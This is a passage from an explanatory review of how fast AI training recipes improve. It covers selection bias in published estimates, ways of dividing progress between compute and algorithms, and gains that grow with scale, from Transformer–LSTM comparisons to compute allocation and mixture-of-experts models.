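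Estimates from published models mostly avoid this kind of double counting. Ho and colleagues (2024) used parameter and token counts, which determine how many operations a run needs. If engineers get more operations out of the same chips, the run appears in the data as bigger, not as having a better recipe.

Byrnes does his own rough check using GPT-2. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training it in early 2019, and seven years later a project called nanochat matched its performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. He attributes a factor of six to cheaper hardware, which leaves a factor of 100, or slightly less than 2× a year, for better algorithms, software and data combined. This estimate excludes hardware gains, but it is weak evidence about current frontier models because GPT-2 is old and small.

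### Recipe quality that the data leave out

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises a more serious problem. In the formula of Ho and colleagues (2024), recipe quality depends only on the date, so a leading company and a university group that publish models on the same day have equally good recipes. In reality, some developers have better recipes than others, and they have some idea of how good their recipe is, for instance from small experiments, when they decide how much data and compute to use.

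To work out what this does to the estimate, Whitfill keeps only the data term of the formula and takes logarithms. He then adds a term for the quality that researchers can't observe:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y−Y₀) − βε

Here ε is positive if a recipe is better than usual for its date and negative if it is worse. Researchers know L, D and Y for each model but not ε, so they fit the equation without the last term. They then estimate the rate of progress as β_year/β.

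Suppose that developers with better recipes also tend to use more data. Then the estimate goes wrong as follows:

1. Models trained on more data have a lower loss for two reasons, the data itself and the better recipes that tend to go with it.
2. Without ε in the equation, the fit attributes both effects to the data, and the estimate of β is too high.
3. Datasets have grown over the years, so an exaggerated β also makes their growth explain too much of the fall in loss. That leaves too little for β_year.
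4. The rate is β_year divided by β. With the top too low and the bottom too high, the estimated rate of progress is too low.

If developers with better recipes use less data, the bias reverses and the estimated rate is too high. Whitfill proves that the bias has the opposite sign to the correlation between recipe quality and dataset size, provided that datasets have grown, more data and later recipes both help, and any negative correlation isn't too strong.

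It isn't clear whether dataset size and recipe quality are positively or negatively correlated. Companies with very large datasets probably have good engineers, who are likely to have good recipes too. But a company whose recipe is far ahead of its competitors' may be able to release the best model without using much data, and then has less reason to collect more.

Whitfill ran a simulation to gauge the size of the bias. He took the actual dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues, set the true rate of progress at 45% a year, and generated recipe qualities with different correlations to the amount of data. The usual method estimated progress at 16.5% a year when the correlation was 0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously, because they depend on how much he assumed recipes vary.

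The one piece of evidence about the real data suggests that the published rate is too high. In experiments that vary the amount of data and keep the recipe fixed, β is about 0.37, whereas Whitfill gives the estimate of Ho and colleagues as about 0.04. Since the rate is β_year/β, he calculates as a first pass that it could be about nine times too high. Dividing the growth rate by nine would lengthen a halving time of eight months to about six years. By his analysis, the correction could be even larger, because the bias that makes β too low also makes β_year too high.

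Selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 0.37 and 0.04, though. Ho and colleagues noticed the mismatch themselves and suggested that it came from the sizes of the models in their dataset. Around 80% of those with known compute lie in a range where Kaplan's and Hoffmann's scaling laws have similar slopes, despite their very different exponents, so the two laws are hard to tell apart using this data. Whitfill also says that the numbers could differ for many reasons besides selection. His argument shows that the bias could be large in either direction, and the factor of nine is best read as an illustration of its possible size.

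Later work supports the premise that recipes differ a great deal within the same period. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates progress that all developers share from differences between companies and between individual models. On mathematics benchmarks, the model-specific differences alone made a model at the 90th percentile 186 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th.

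Whitfill thinks the problem affects almost all estimates from published models. The estimate based on stitched benchmarks is partly protected, because Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect of compute within generations of models that share a recipe. Unobserved differences in quality can't distort that step if the recipe is the same. However, the result depends on twelve models from a single company. Whitfill prefers experiments in which researchers assign the recipe or the compute at random.

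### An overall judgement

In February 2026 Anson Ho surveyed the estimates for Epoch AI and added one by Whitfill and two co-authors, who had fitted a statistical model to more recent data and found about 3× a year. With everything in the same unit, the main results are:

| What researchers measured | Central estimate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, scaling law with a date (2022) | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
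| Language models, scaling law with a date (2024) | about 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Language models, statistical model by Whitfill and co-authors (2025) | 3× | 2–40× |
| Stitched benchmarks, payoff from compute taken from Llama models (2025) | 6× | 1–50× |
| Catching up, cheapest model at each level (2025) | 16× or 57× | 2–200× (Scher's overall view) |

Ho's own best guess, counting all training compute including post-training, is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, though he says the figure could easily shift from day to day. He calls Whitfill's criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own 2024 paper, but still thinks there is a decent case for a rate of several times a year. Different approaches all suggest a rate in that range, as do individual comparisons. For instance, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does much better on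 MMLU, an improvement that works out to 2–5× a year.

The agreement between approaches is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them use published models and could share the same bias. Ho's central figure of 10× a year is higher than most of those in the table, partly because the older estimates leave out post-training, where much of the recent progress has been. Ho himself has doubts about the figure. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's recipe would be about a million times more efficient than that of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their algorithms don't look that different. He suspects that much of the estimated improvement comes from better data and from gains that grow with scale.

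Gundlach's experiments give a lower estimate of algorithmic progress, about 1.6× a year with data and model size held fixed. This is compatible with the higher estimates, which include better data and, in most cases, the effects of scale. But it suggests that the model recipe alone improves much more slowly than 10× a year.

Later papers cite different parts of this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2–6× a year, based on a 2024 study, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives 3–60×. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) lists the 2022 and 2024 estimates next to one of about 3× from *The Price of Progress* (2025). That last figure measures how much cheaper it has become to run a model of a given quality, after allowing for cheaper hardware, so its closeness to the training estimates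 does not confirm them.

Forecasts depend heavily on which estimate of algorithmic progress is used. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies hardware improvements of 1.5× a year by spending growth of 2.5× and by algorithmic progress to get a deliberately conservative 10× a year for effective compute. This implies algorithmic progress of a little under 3× a year. With the 6× estimate, which the paper also cites, effective compute would grow more than 22-fold a year.

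## What share of progress is attributed to algorithms

The share of progress attributed to algorithms depends on how fast they improve relative to the growth of training compute over the same years. A threefold annual gain in efficiency would account for most of the progress if compute grew by 10% a year, but only a small share if compute grew a thousandfold. Researchers and forecasters have made this comparison in several ways, and their estimates of the algorithmic share mostly fall between 5% and 70%.

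### Counting orders of magnitude

Effective compute is the compute-equivalent gain f times training compute C, so its logarithm is a sum:

log(effective compute) = log f + log C

The recipe's log share is the fraction of this sum's growth that comes from log f. Logarithms suit the problem because, under a simple scaling law, every tenfold increase in effective compute lowers the loss by the same percentage, whether the increase comes from chips or recipes.

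Ho and colleagues extrapolated a 22,000-fold efficiency gain for 2014 to 2023, which is 4.34 orders of magnitude (powers of ten). If training compute grew about 10-million-fold over the same period, that adds another 7 orders, and algorithms' share is 4.34/11.34, or 38%. The paper's figures for compute growth are somewhat inconsistent. A chart shows 17-million-fold growth, which also gives 38%, but the figure in the text is about a million-fold, which gives 42%. The six-month doubling time cited in the paper compounds to only about 260,000-fold in nine years, for a share of 44%.

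The same arithmetic works for annual rates, where the dispute over how fast recipes improve makes a much bigger difference:

| Efficiency gain per year | Recipe's share if compute grows 4× a year | Recipe's share if compute grows 5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 33% | 30% |
| 3× | 44% | 41% |
| 10× | 62% | 59% |
| 50× | 74% | 71% |

The rows span the 80% interval that Anson Ho gives in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is 10×, while the older estimates are closer to 3×. Moving from 3× to 10× makes recipes the larger cause of progress instead of the smaller one, so any log share depends mostly on the rate assumed.

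### Averaging over every order

Researchers can also divide the improvement in performance itself among its causes, but the result may depend on which cause they add first. Suppose a model has a loss of 4.0. More compute would halve it, a better recipe would cut it by a fifth, and the two together would bring it down to 1.6. The recipe accounts for 0.8 of the total reduction of 2.4 if it is added first, but only 0.4 if it is added after the compute.

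- If compute comes first, the loss falls from 4.0 to 2.0, and the recipe then takes it from 2.0 to 1.6. The recipe gets credit for 0.4 of the total fall of 2.4, or 17%.
- If the recipe comes first, the loss falls from 4.0 to 3.2, and compute then takes it from 3.2 to 1.6. The recipe gets credit for 0.8, or 33%.

A Shapley share is a cause's average contribution over every possible order of adding the causes. Here the recipe's average is 0.6, or 25% of the improvement, and compute accounts for the other 75%. With three causes, there are six possible orders. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the shares always add up to the whole improvement, and that no other method combines this with certain other desirable properties, such as giving interchangeable causes equal shares.

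Averaging removes the effect of order, but the recipe's share still depends on the unit of measurement. Measured in perplexity (e^L) instead of loss, the same models in the example improve from 54.6 to 5.0. The recipe's share is 5% if it comes last and 61% if it comes first, with an average of 33%. On a logarithmic scale of loss, the share is 24% in either order.

### Image classifiers and language models up to 2022

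Erdil and Besiroglu calculated Shapley shares for image classifiers, and Ho and colleagues did the same for language models. Both groups changed one input at a time, including the date, in their fitted formulas. They did not train the intermediate models, such as an AlexNet with ten times the compute. The "algorithmic" share is therefore the predicted effect of moving a typical training recipe from one date to another, and any error in the estimated rate of progress carries over to it.

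These are some of the results for image classifiers:

| Change of model | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | none |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet50 to ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Across all the pairs Erdil and Besiroglu examined, algorithms accounted for 25–70% of the improvement and compute for roughly 30–55%. They conclude that the two were about equally important, with algorithms mattering more early on and compute more later. Repeating the calculation in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers) made little difference. For example, the algorithmic share of the improvement from AlexNet to ViT-e was 40% instead of 42%.

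For language models, compute had the larger share in every comparison. The starting points in the table are a recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads text one token at a time, an LSTM, which is a more refined RNN, and an early Transformer:

| Change of model | Algorithms | More parameters and data |
|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 44% | 57% |
| RNN (2012) to GPT-2 | 33% | 68% |
| RNN (2012) to Gopher | 22% | 79% |
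| LSTM (2016) to GPT-3 | 10% | 90% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 | 5% | 95% |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher | 13% | 87% |

Across their comparisons, Ho and colleagues attribute 5–40% of progress to algorithms and 60–95% to scale, and they say the algorithmic share has fallen over time. It does fall in the comparisons that start from the 2012 network, but in those that start from the 2018 Transformer, it rises from 5% for GPT-2 to 13% for Gopher, released two years later. Anson Ho has since said that he wouldn't give the decline much weight. The individual figures are also fragile. The algorithmic share between the RNN and GPT-2 was 25% in the first version of the paper, not 33%, and Ho and colleagues offer the published figures only as illustrations.

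Algorithms' share of progress can halve even if algorithms keep improving at the same rate, so a real decline wouldn't mean that researchers were running out of ideas. Ho and colleagues saw no slowdown in algorithmic progress after 2018 and think the share most likely fell because spending on compute took off.

Both sets of results are dated, because they cover models released by 2022, before reasoning models became common. Developers train reasoning models with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

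### More recent shares

Forecasters who try to account for newer methods tend to attribute about half of progress to algorithms. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimates algorithmic progress at 4.5× a year. This is higher than the usual 3× estimate, which is based on loss, because reinforcement learning and better data can improve performance on real tasks without lowering the loss much. Training compute had also been growing 4.5× a year, so the log share for algorithms is 50%. The author expects compute growth to slow to about 3.5× a year, partly because training runs can't keep getting longer, which would raise the share to 55%. The 4.5× for algorithms is the author's best guess from eyeballing the gains, and the author says it is very sensitive to the choice of benchmarks.

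Another forecaster estimated 55% using a different method. He combined several kinds of evidence into a rate of about 4× a year, raised it to 6.3× to account for improvements that help more at larger scales, and compared this with compute growth of 4.5×. Ho's informal estimate at the time was about 50%, higher than in his paper mainly because it included improvements made after the main training run. These forecasters read and commented on one another's work, so the agreement among their three estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently.

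*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gives a similar figure for a different outcome, the time people save on professional tasks when they use newer models. It attributes 56% of the time saved to training compute and 44% to algorithms. The 44% is a residual, however, so it also includes users getting better at working with AI.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* comes to a much more compute-heavy conclusion: scale explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Its authors fitted a regression to 809 models and used it to explain the difference between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. After a correction for guessing, the score rose from 30% to 85%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. The regression breaks this down as follows:

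- more training compute: +2.9
- progress shared by all developers: +0.7
- advantages specific to the company: +0.3
- everything specific to the model: −1.3

Compute accounts for about 115% of the improvement. One reason is a very high outside estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. If GPT-4.5 had used only as much as Grok 4, the same regression coefficient would put compute's contribution at 2.2, or 87%. Scale remained the main cause when the analysis was repeated without such outside estimates.

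The paper left out reasoning models because its data didn't include the compute these models use while answering. That probably explains part of the gap between its result and Redwood Research's, which gives a lot of weight to OpenAI's o1 and o3. With ten reasoning models added, frontier progress depended less on scale, although scale was still the largest factor.

For small models, the same regression gives the opposite result. Nvidia's Minitron 4B scored 18.0% with one-fiftieth of the compute used for Google's Flan-UL2, which scored 16.6%. The smaller compute budget contributed −1.4 and better recipes about +1.5, for a total of roughly +0.1. As shares of the improvement, these would be −1,400% and 1,500%.

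### When two causes multiply

The difficulty with such figures lies in the idea of a share, though it can look like a fault in the statistics. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, begins with an answerable question: whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Physicists can calculate the two forces separately and compare them, because each has its own law and their effects add. The compute-equivalent gain and training compute multiply, so their contributions can't be separated in the same way.

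If recipes become three times as efficient while compute grows fourfold, effective compute grows 12-fold, from 1 unit to 12. The better recipe alone would have added 2 units, and the extra compute alone would have added 3. The other 6 of the 11 new units require both changes. Without the better recipe, 8 of the 11 would disappear, and without the extra compute, 9 would. By this measure, the recipe is responsible for 73% of the growth and compute for 82%. A log share gives the recipe 44% and a Shapley share gives it 45%, but both divide the 6 joint units by convention, so neither can establish how much credit the recipe deserves for them.

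Using logarithms is arguably more than a convention if capability rises by a fixed amount with every doubling of effective compute. The contributions of compute and algorithms then add up on the capability scale, so log shares are the correct way to divide the improvement when explaining a trend on that scale. But the division depends on the scale chosen, and accuracy, loss and perplexity can each give a different answer.

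The defence also applies only to the growth of an ability, not to the ability itself, which needs both a recipe and compute. A log share of 44% for one year's growth therefore doesn't mean that researchers supplied 44% of the finished model's ability.

Some recipes are also valuable because they let developers use more compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer has a compute-equivalent gain of 9.6, or about 23% of all algorithmic progress over nine years on a log scale. They add that this could be too low if the architecture also made it easier to use large amounts of compute effectively. In that case, some of the progress that the estimates attribute to compute depended on the Transformer.

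Philosophers disagree about whether causes can have shares. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, argue that one particular event can't be more of a cause than another. They describe a forest fire that starts when lightning strikes a tree. Without oxygen there would have been no fire, whereas a careless smoker might have started one without the lightning. Oxygen therefore contributed more if contribution is measured by how necessary each cause was. But forests always contain oxygen and seldom burn, so lightning came much closer to being sufficient. Baron and colleagues see no clear reason to prefer one measure over the other.

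Their position is controversial, and they accept that general causes can plausibly differ in strength, as smoking and obesity might as causes of heart disease. Their practical advice is useful whether or not their position is right. When three people pour chemicals into a lake, we can ask how much pollution each person caused without asking how much of a cause each person was.

Shares of variance also depend on which models are sampled. In the regression on 809 models, compute explains 32% of the differences in performance and shared algorithmic progress less than 10%. But all the models came out within two and a half years, which left little time for shared progress to accumulate, while the model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as the one at the 5th. A sample with a longer period and more similar compute budgets could reverse the ranking even if both causes worked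 the same way. Northcott, extending a 1974 critique by the biologist Richard Lewontin, argues that this kind of analysis is a poor way to measure the importance of causes in biology, and the same caution applies here.

### Two questions with definite answers

Two other questions avoid the problem because they are counterfactual: how good would a model be with the old recipe and the new compute, and how good would it be with the new recipe and the old compute?

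In some fields, researchers can test new software on old hardware and old software on new hardware. Ho and colleagues describe one such test, a "time leap challenge" for SAT solvers, which are programs that look for a way to make a complicated logical formula true. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems. The experiment compares software and hardware progress directly, without assigning a percentage to either.

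For neural networks, the easier comparison is to apply new methods with old amounts of compute. Andrej Karpathy retrained a 1989 network for recognizing handwritten digits using modern techniques, and its error rate fell by about 60% without any increase in model size, compute or data. For language models, Redwood Research guesses that a system trained with GPT-4's compute and the latest methods of 2025 wouldn't be much worse than o3.

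The regression in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* implies an answer to both questions for Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. The table shows the predicted scores on MMLU-Pro, first with the paper's figure for GPT-4.5's compute and then with the lower figure, holding the regression coefficient fixed:

| Combination | GPT-4.5 at 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | GPT-4.5 at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
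| Llama 2's recipe, GPT-4.5's compute | 89% | 80% |
| GPT-4.5's recipe, Llama 2's compute | 23% | 38% |

The actual scores were 30% for Llama 2 and 85% for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5's recipe comes out worse than Llama 2's with the higher figure, which is hard to believe, and moderately better with the lower one. The questions have definite answers, but answering them correctly still takes good data. The regression also assumes that every recipe benefits equally from extra compute, and its "recipe" includes the training data and any measurement errors.

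The relevant comparison for researchers' contribution is between the model developers built and the one the old recipe would have produced with the same compute. The difference in performance is what better recipes added, including improvements that work only at large scale. How much of that gain researchers deserve credit for is a separate question.

Testing the new recipe with the old amount of compute is more useful for judging what a developer with a small budget can now achieve. It can be an unfair measure of researchers' work, because they design recipes for the compute they expect to have. A miniature Vision Transformer performed poorly when Karpathy gave it the same compute as the 1989 network, although much larger versions are among the best image classifiers.

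Running the old recipe with new compute is the more expensive experiment, and developers have little reason to spend a frontier budget on an outdated method. Researchers therefore have to train old recipes at small sizes and extrapolate, so their answer depends on whether the gap between old and new recipes stays the same as compute grows.

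## Gains that grow with the size of the training run

Suppose two training recipes reach the same loss at 10¹² FLOP. Above that, the older recipe's loss falls with compute C as C^−0.05 and the newer recipe's as C^−0.06. The exponents barely differ, but the gap between the recipes depends on how much compute developers use.

Let C be the older recipe's compute and C′ the amount with which the newer recipe reaches the same loss. Setting the two losses equal gives

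(C′/10¹²)^0.06 = (C/10¹²)^0.05

and dividing C by C′ gives the compute-equivalent gain:

f(C) = (C/10¹²)^(1/6)

The gain is 10 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 100 at 10²⁴ FLOP, although the newer recipe is the same at both. If budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, the gain rises each year by a factor of 4.1^(1/6), or about 26%. Someone who compared each year's models with the older recipe would find steady algorithmic progress even if nobody had discovered anything since the newer recipe came out.

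The size of a scale-dependent gain like this also depends on which recipe's budget the calculation starts from. If the newer recipe has 10¹⁸ FLOP, the older one needs 16 times as much to match it, and that factor grows by about 33% a year. The two starting points give the same result only when the gain is constant.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that a better exponent has the same effect as faster growth in compute. In the example, the newer recipe's loss falls as quickly when budgets grow 4.1-fold a year as the older recipe's would if they grew 5.4-fold. A developer with a fixed budget gets only a one-time improvement from switching recipes.

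Most estimates of algorithmic progress assume that a gain is the same at every level of training compute, as Ho and colleagues did for their capability scale. When a gain grows with the size of the training run, these estimates may therefore count part of that growth as progress over time. Researchers would have to compare training recipes at several very different compute budgets to tell the two effects apart.

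### Most changes add little

Gundlach and colleagues made such comparisons on small language models, hoping to find the individual changes behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated in 2024. They published their results in November 2025 and have since revised several main figures, so commentary on the paper often quotes the older ones.

They began with ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. An ablation removes one component of a recipe to measure its contribution. For each component, they swapped in an older alternative, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could achieve.

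| Newer component | Older alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer's main computation | Normalization after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| Newer learning rate schedules | Older schedules | less than 1.05× |

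Normalization keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, position encoding gives the model each token's position in the text, and the activation function is the nonlinear step in each layer. Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers that introduce a new component tend to report larger gains for it than later comparisons do.

The combined gains were also smaller than the product of the individual gains. The team built a "Retro" Transformer with four of the newer components reversed. Multiplying the individual gains predicts that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but it measured 1.33 times as efficient. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, while multiplication predicts 21.7 times.

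Gundlach and colleagues suggest that removing one component from a modern recipe does extra damage because the remaining components no longer fit together, much as a Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T. If so, ablations overstate what each invention contributed when it was new. But the size of the shortfall is uncertain. The 1.33 comes from lines fitted through many runs, while individual training curves give 2.7, much closer to the prediction. For the LSTM, the individual curves give 5.9, even further below the predicted 21.7.

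Earlier in 2025, Josephson and his colleagues at the University of Chicago had done a similar study, led by Jack Sanderson. They used a scaled-down GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters and found a combined gain of about 3.5x from three improvements: layer normalization, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention. The two results aren't directly comparable, because FlashAttention makes training faster without reducing the number of operations, so it wouldn't count as a gain measured in FLOP.

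Even with generous allowances, a handful of improvements between 1.05× and 2× can't produce a gain in the thousands. Either the list is missing many more improvements, or some changes help large models far more than small ones.

### From LSTMs to Transformers

An LSTM stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory, which it updates at each token. A Transformer can look back directly at any earlier token in its context window. This difference should matter more as models become good enough to use subtle information from far back in a text.

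Gundlach and colleagues measured the effect of scale by training Transformers and LSTMs of different sizes on the same web text. The Transformers had from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs from 1.6 million to about 20 million. For each architecture, they tested eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes and used the results to choose the rate for every run. They then subtracted an assumed floor of 1.9 from the losses and fitted a power law to the best result at each level of compute.

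| Architecture | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 0.067 |

The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the components added since 2017 give roughly the same gain at every size tested. The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower, so its disadvantage grows with compute. This explains the increase from 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 to 29× at a loss of 4.4.

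Other evidence on whether architecture changes the exponent is mixed. In a 2021 study of speech models, Droppo and Elibol also found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs. But in 2017, Hestness and colleagues found no difference between the LSTM and another network of the same family. In 2022, Bansal and colleagues found little difference between several designs for translation, including one that mixed LSTM and Transformer parts. Those two studies measured how loss falls with more data, not more compute, so they don't directly contradict the newer result.

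### Correcting Kaplan's ratio

The other large scale-dependent gain came from the change in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. Here Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments. They took Hoffmann's fitted formula for the loss as correct and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's advice:

1. For a budget C, find the number of parameters N and tokens D that Kaplan's rule recommends. N grows as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27.
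2. Put N and D into Hoffmann's formula, L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28, to get the loss.
3. Find the smallest budget that reaches the same loss with the best possible split.
4. Divide C by that smaller budget.

Working this through for several budgets gives the following gains:

| Compute under Kaplan's rule | Gain from the better split |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 1.5× |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.0× |
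| 10²² FLOP | 3.4× |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 18× |

The gain falls at first because the two rules give increasingly similar models, which nearly match around 10¹⁹ FLOP. Beyond that, the rules diverge. At 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives about 40 billion parameters and about as many tokens, while Hoffmann's formula gives roughly 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens. Most of the larger model's avoidable loss comes from having too little text, and it shrinks very slowly because Kaplan's rule adds text so slowly. At large budgets, the gain grows roughly with the square root of compute.

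In this case, the gain grows because the older rule gives worse results the further developers follow it, not because either recipe's architecture has a better exponent. In practice, developers didn't follow the rule all the way. For a budget of Gopher's size, about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives some 720 billion parameters and 115 billion tokens. Gopher had well under half as many parameters and was trained on more than twice as much text. According to the same loss formula, the better split would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of 13 relative to Kaplan's recommendation, but only by about 4 relative to Gopher. The second figure is in line with the twofold to fourfold saving that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, and it is a better measure of how much the correction helped developers at the time.

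### Adding up the gains

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, around 10²² FLOP on their trendline. They estimate a total gain of 3,360× over the LSTM, compared with 6,930× in the November 2025 version. Replacing the LSTM with a Transformer that follows Kaplan's rule accounts for 352×, and correcting the rule accounts for another 3.7×. In log terms, these two changes make up 88% of the total. The rest is a factor of about 2.6, close to the product of the 1.33× from the newer components and an assumed 2× for mixture-of-experts models.

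A 3,360-fold gain since 2012 is about 2.1× a year. The 22,000-fold extrapolation is about 6.5 times larger. Better data, better tokenizers or many small untested improvements could explain the difference, or the extrapolation could be too high, given how little of it anyone has observed directly.

If this account is right, a rate of algorithmic progress has meaning only relative to a reference recipe. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, all with the same recipe and each trained with more compute than the last. The series' compute-equivalent gain grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2× when measured against dense Transformers, which use all their parameters on every token. When the reference is Transformers that follow Kaplan's rule, the growth rate changes over the series.

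Even with perfect measurements, two teams could correctly report growth of 63% and 0% if they used different baselines. A high growth rate relative to an LSTM also doesn't guarantee that next year's training recipe will be better than this year's.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

By the 6ND rule, the largest Transformer run in the experiments took only about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the fitted lines across almost five orders of magnitude. All the final runs together took three days on eight V100 graphics processors, a chip from 2017. In his newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho calls this kind of extrapolation heroic and adds that how strongly the gains depend on scale might change with scale.

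Small errors in the exponents produce very large errors in the estimated gain over such a distance. In their sensitivity analysis, Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the Transformer's exponent and the LSTM's by 25% in each direction. When they kept the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they changed only the exponent, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×, but this also changes the predicted losses in the range where they have measurements, so the narrower range is fairer. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in either case, so the claim that they dominate is much more secure than any estimate of their size.

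The statistical error in the exponents is at most 0.001, far smaller than 25%. The team is more worried about tuning. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it doesn't memorize a small dataset, shows how much this could matter. The best pre-Transformer LSTM recipes used it, but it hurts performance when there is plenty of web text, and removing it lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. By the LSTM's own scaling law, achieving the same improvement with compute alone would take about eight times as much, which matches the Transformer's advantage in the smallest comparison. The team trained its LSTMs without dropout, but nobody knows whether other changes would help as much.

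The total also combines two scaling laws that give different exponents for Transformers. The reducible part of the loss falls as C^−0.093 in the team's own experiments, but as C^−0.154 in Hoffmann's formula, which supplies the 3.7×. Hoffmann's group used different text and a different tokenizer, and either can change an exponent, so the mismatch isn't an obvious mistake, but it is a reason to treat 3,360× as a rough order of magnitude.

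Anson Ho finds the argument persuasive overall and gives it a lot of weight, but he doesn't want to rely too heavily on a single paper. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* likewise attributes progress in the core learning algorithm to the Transformer plus perhaps another factor of 10 since 2018, but it takes much of its evidence from the same paper, so its agreement is not independent.

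### Do mixture-of-experts gains grow too?

The assumed 2× gain for mixture-of-experts models may be the weakest number in the calculation. Gundlach and colleagues took it from earlier papers because these models are hard to train at small sizes, and they treated it as constant. Researchers who have studied how these models scale disagree about whether the gain shrinks, stays the same or grows.

A mixture-of-experts model can store more than a dense one without doing more arithmetic per token. In 2022, Clark and colleagues found that the advantage shrank as models got bigger and would eventually vanish. But they had trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens.

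Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, ran over 100 experiments varying both the amount of data and the size of the experts. They concluded that the advantage grows with compute. A mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP would match a dense model trained with 20 times the compute, and beyond 10²⁵ FLOP the factor would exceed 40. Their fitted exponents help explain the disagreement. Loss falls more slowly with added parameters in mixture-of-experts models than in dense ones (0.115 against 0.126) but faster with added data (0.147 against 0.127). Dense models therefore catch up if models grow while data stays fixed, but fall further behind if data grows too, as it does in practice.

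In a later and larger study, *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) also found a growing gain, though a smaller one. They trained more than 300 models at Ant Group, and the gain rose as a power of compute. It was also larger when each token used a smaller fraction of the experts. For one design, they predicted a gain of more than 7× at 10²² FLOP. To check this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model had a slightly lower final loss and did slightly better on a range of tasks, with less than a seventh of the compute.

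That test makes a 7× gain more believable than the 20× to 40× from the earlier study, whose largest models had only 3.7 billion parameters in total. But it confirms the size of the gain at only one budget, so it doesn't show how quickly the gain grows. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical analysis, identifies conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law and leaves the exponents unchanged. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) reports that the benefits of scaling these models vary considerably between tasks.

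Even if the gain grows, it seems to grow slowly. In Krajewski and colleagues' results, it roughly doubles as compute rises 100,000-fold, whereas the exponents from the small experiments imply that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would rise almost 90-fold over the same range. The starting level probably matters more for the total. Using 7× instead of 2× would raise the total from 3,360× to nearly 12,000×. But as Gundlach and colleagues point out in their latest revision, most of the better ways of choosing the number and size of experts came after 2023, so most of the extra gain falls after the period their estimate covers.

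### The discovery or the compute?

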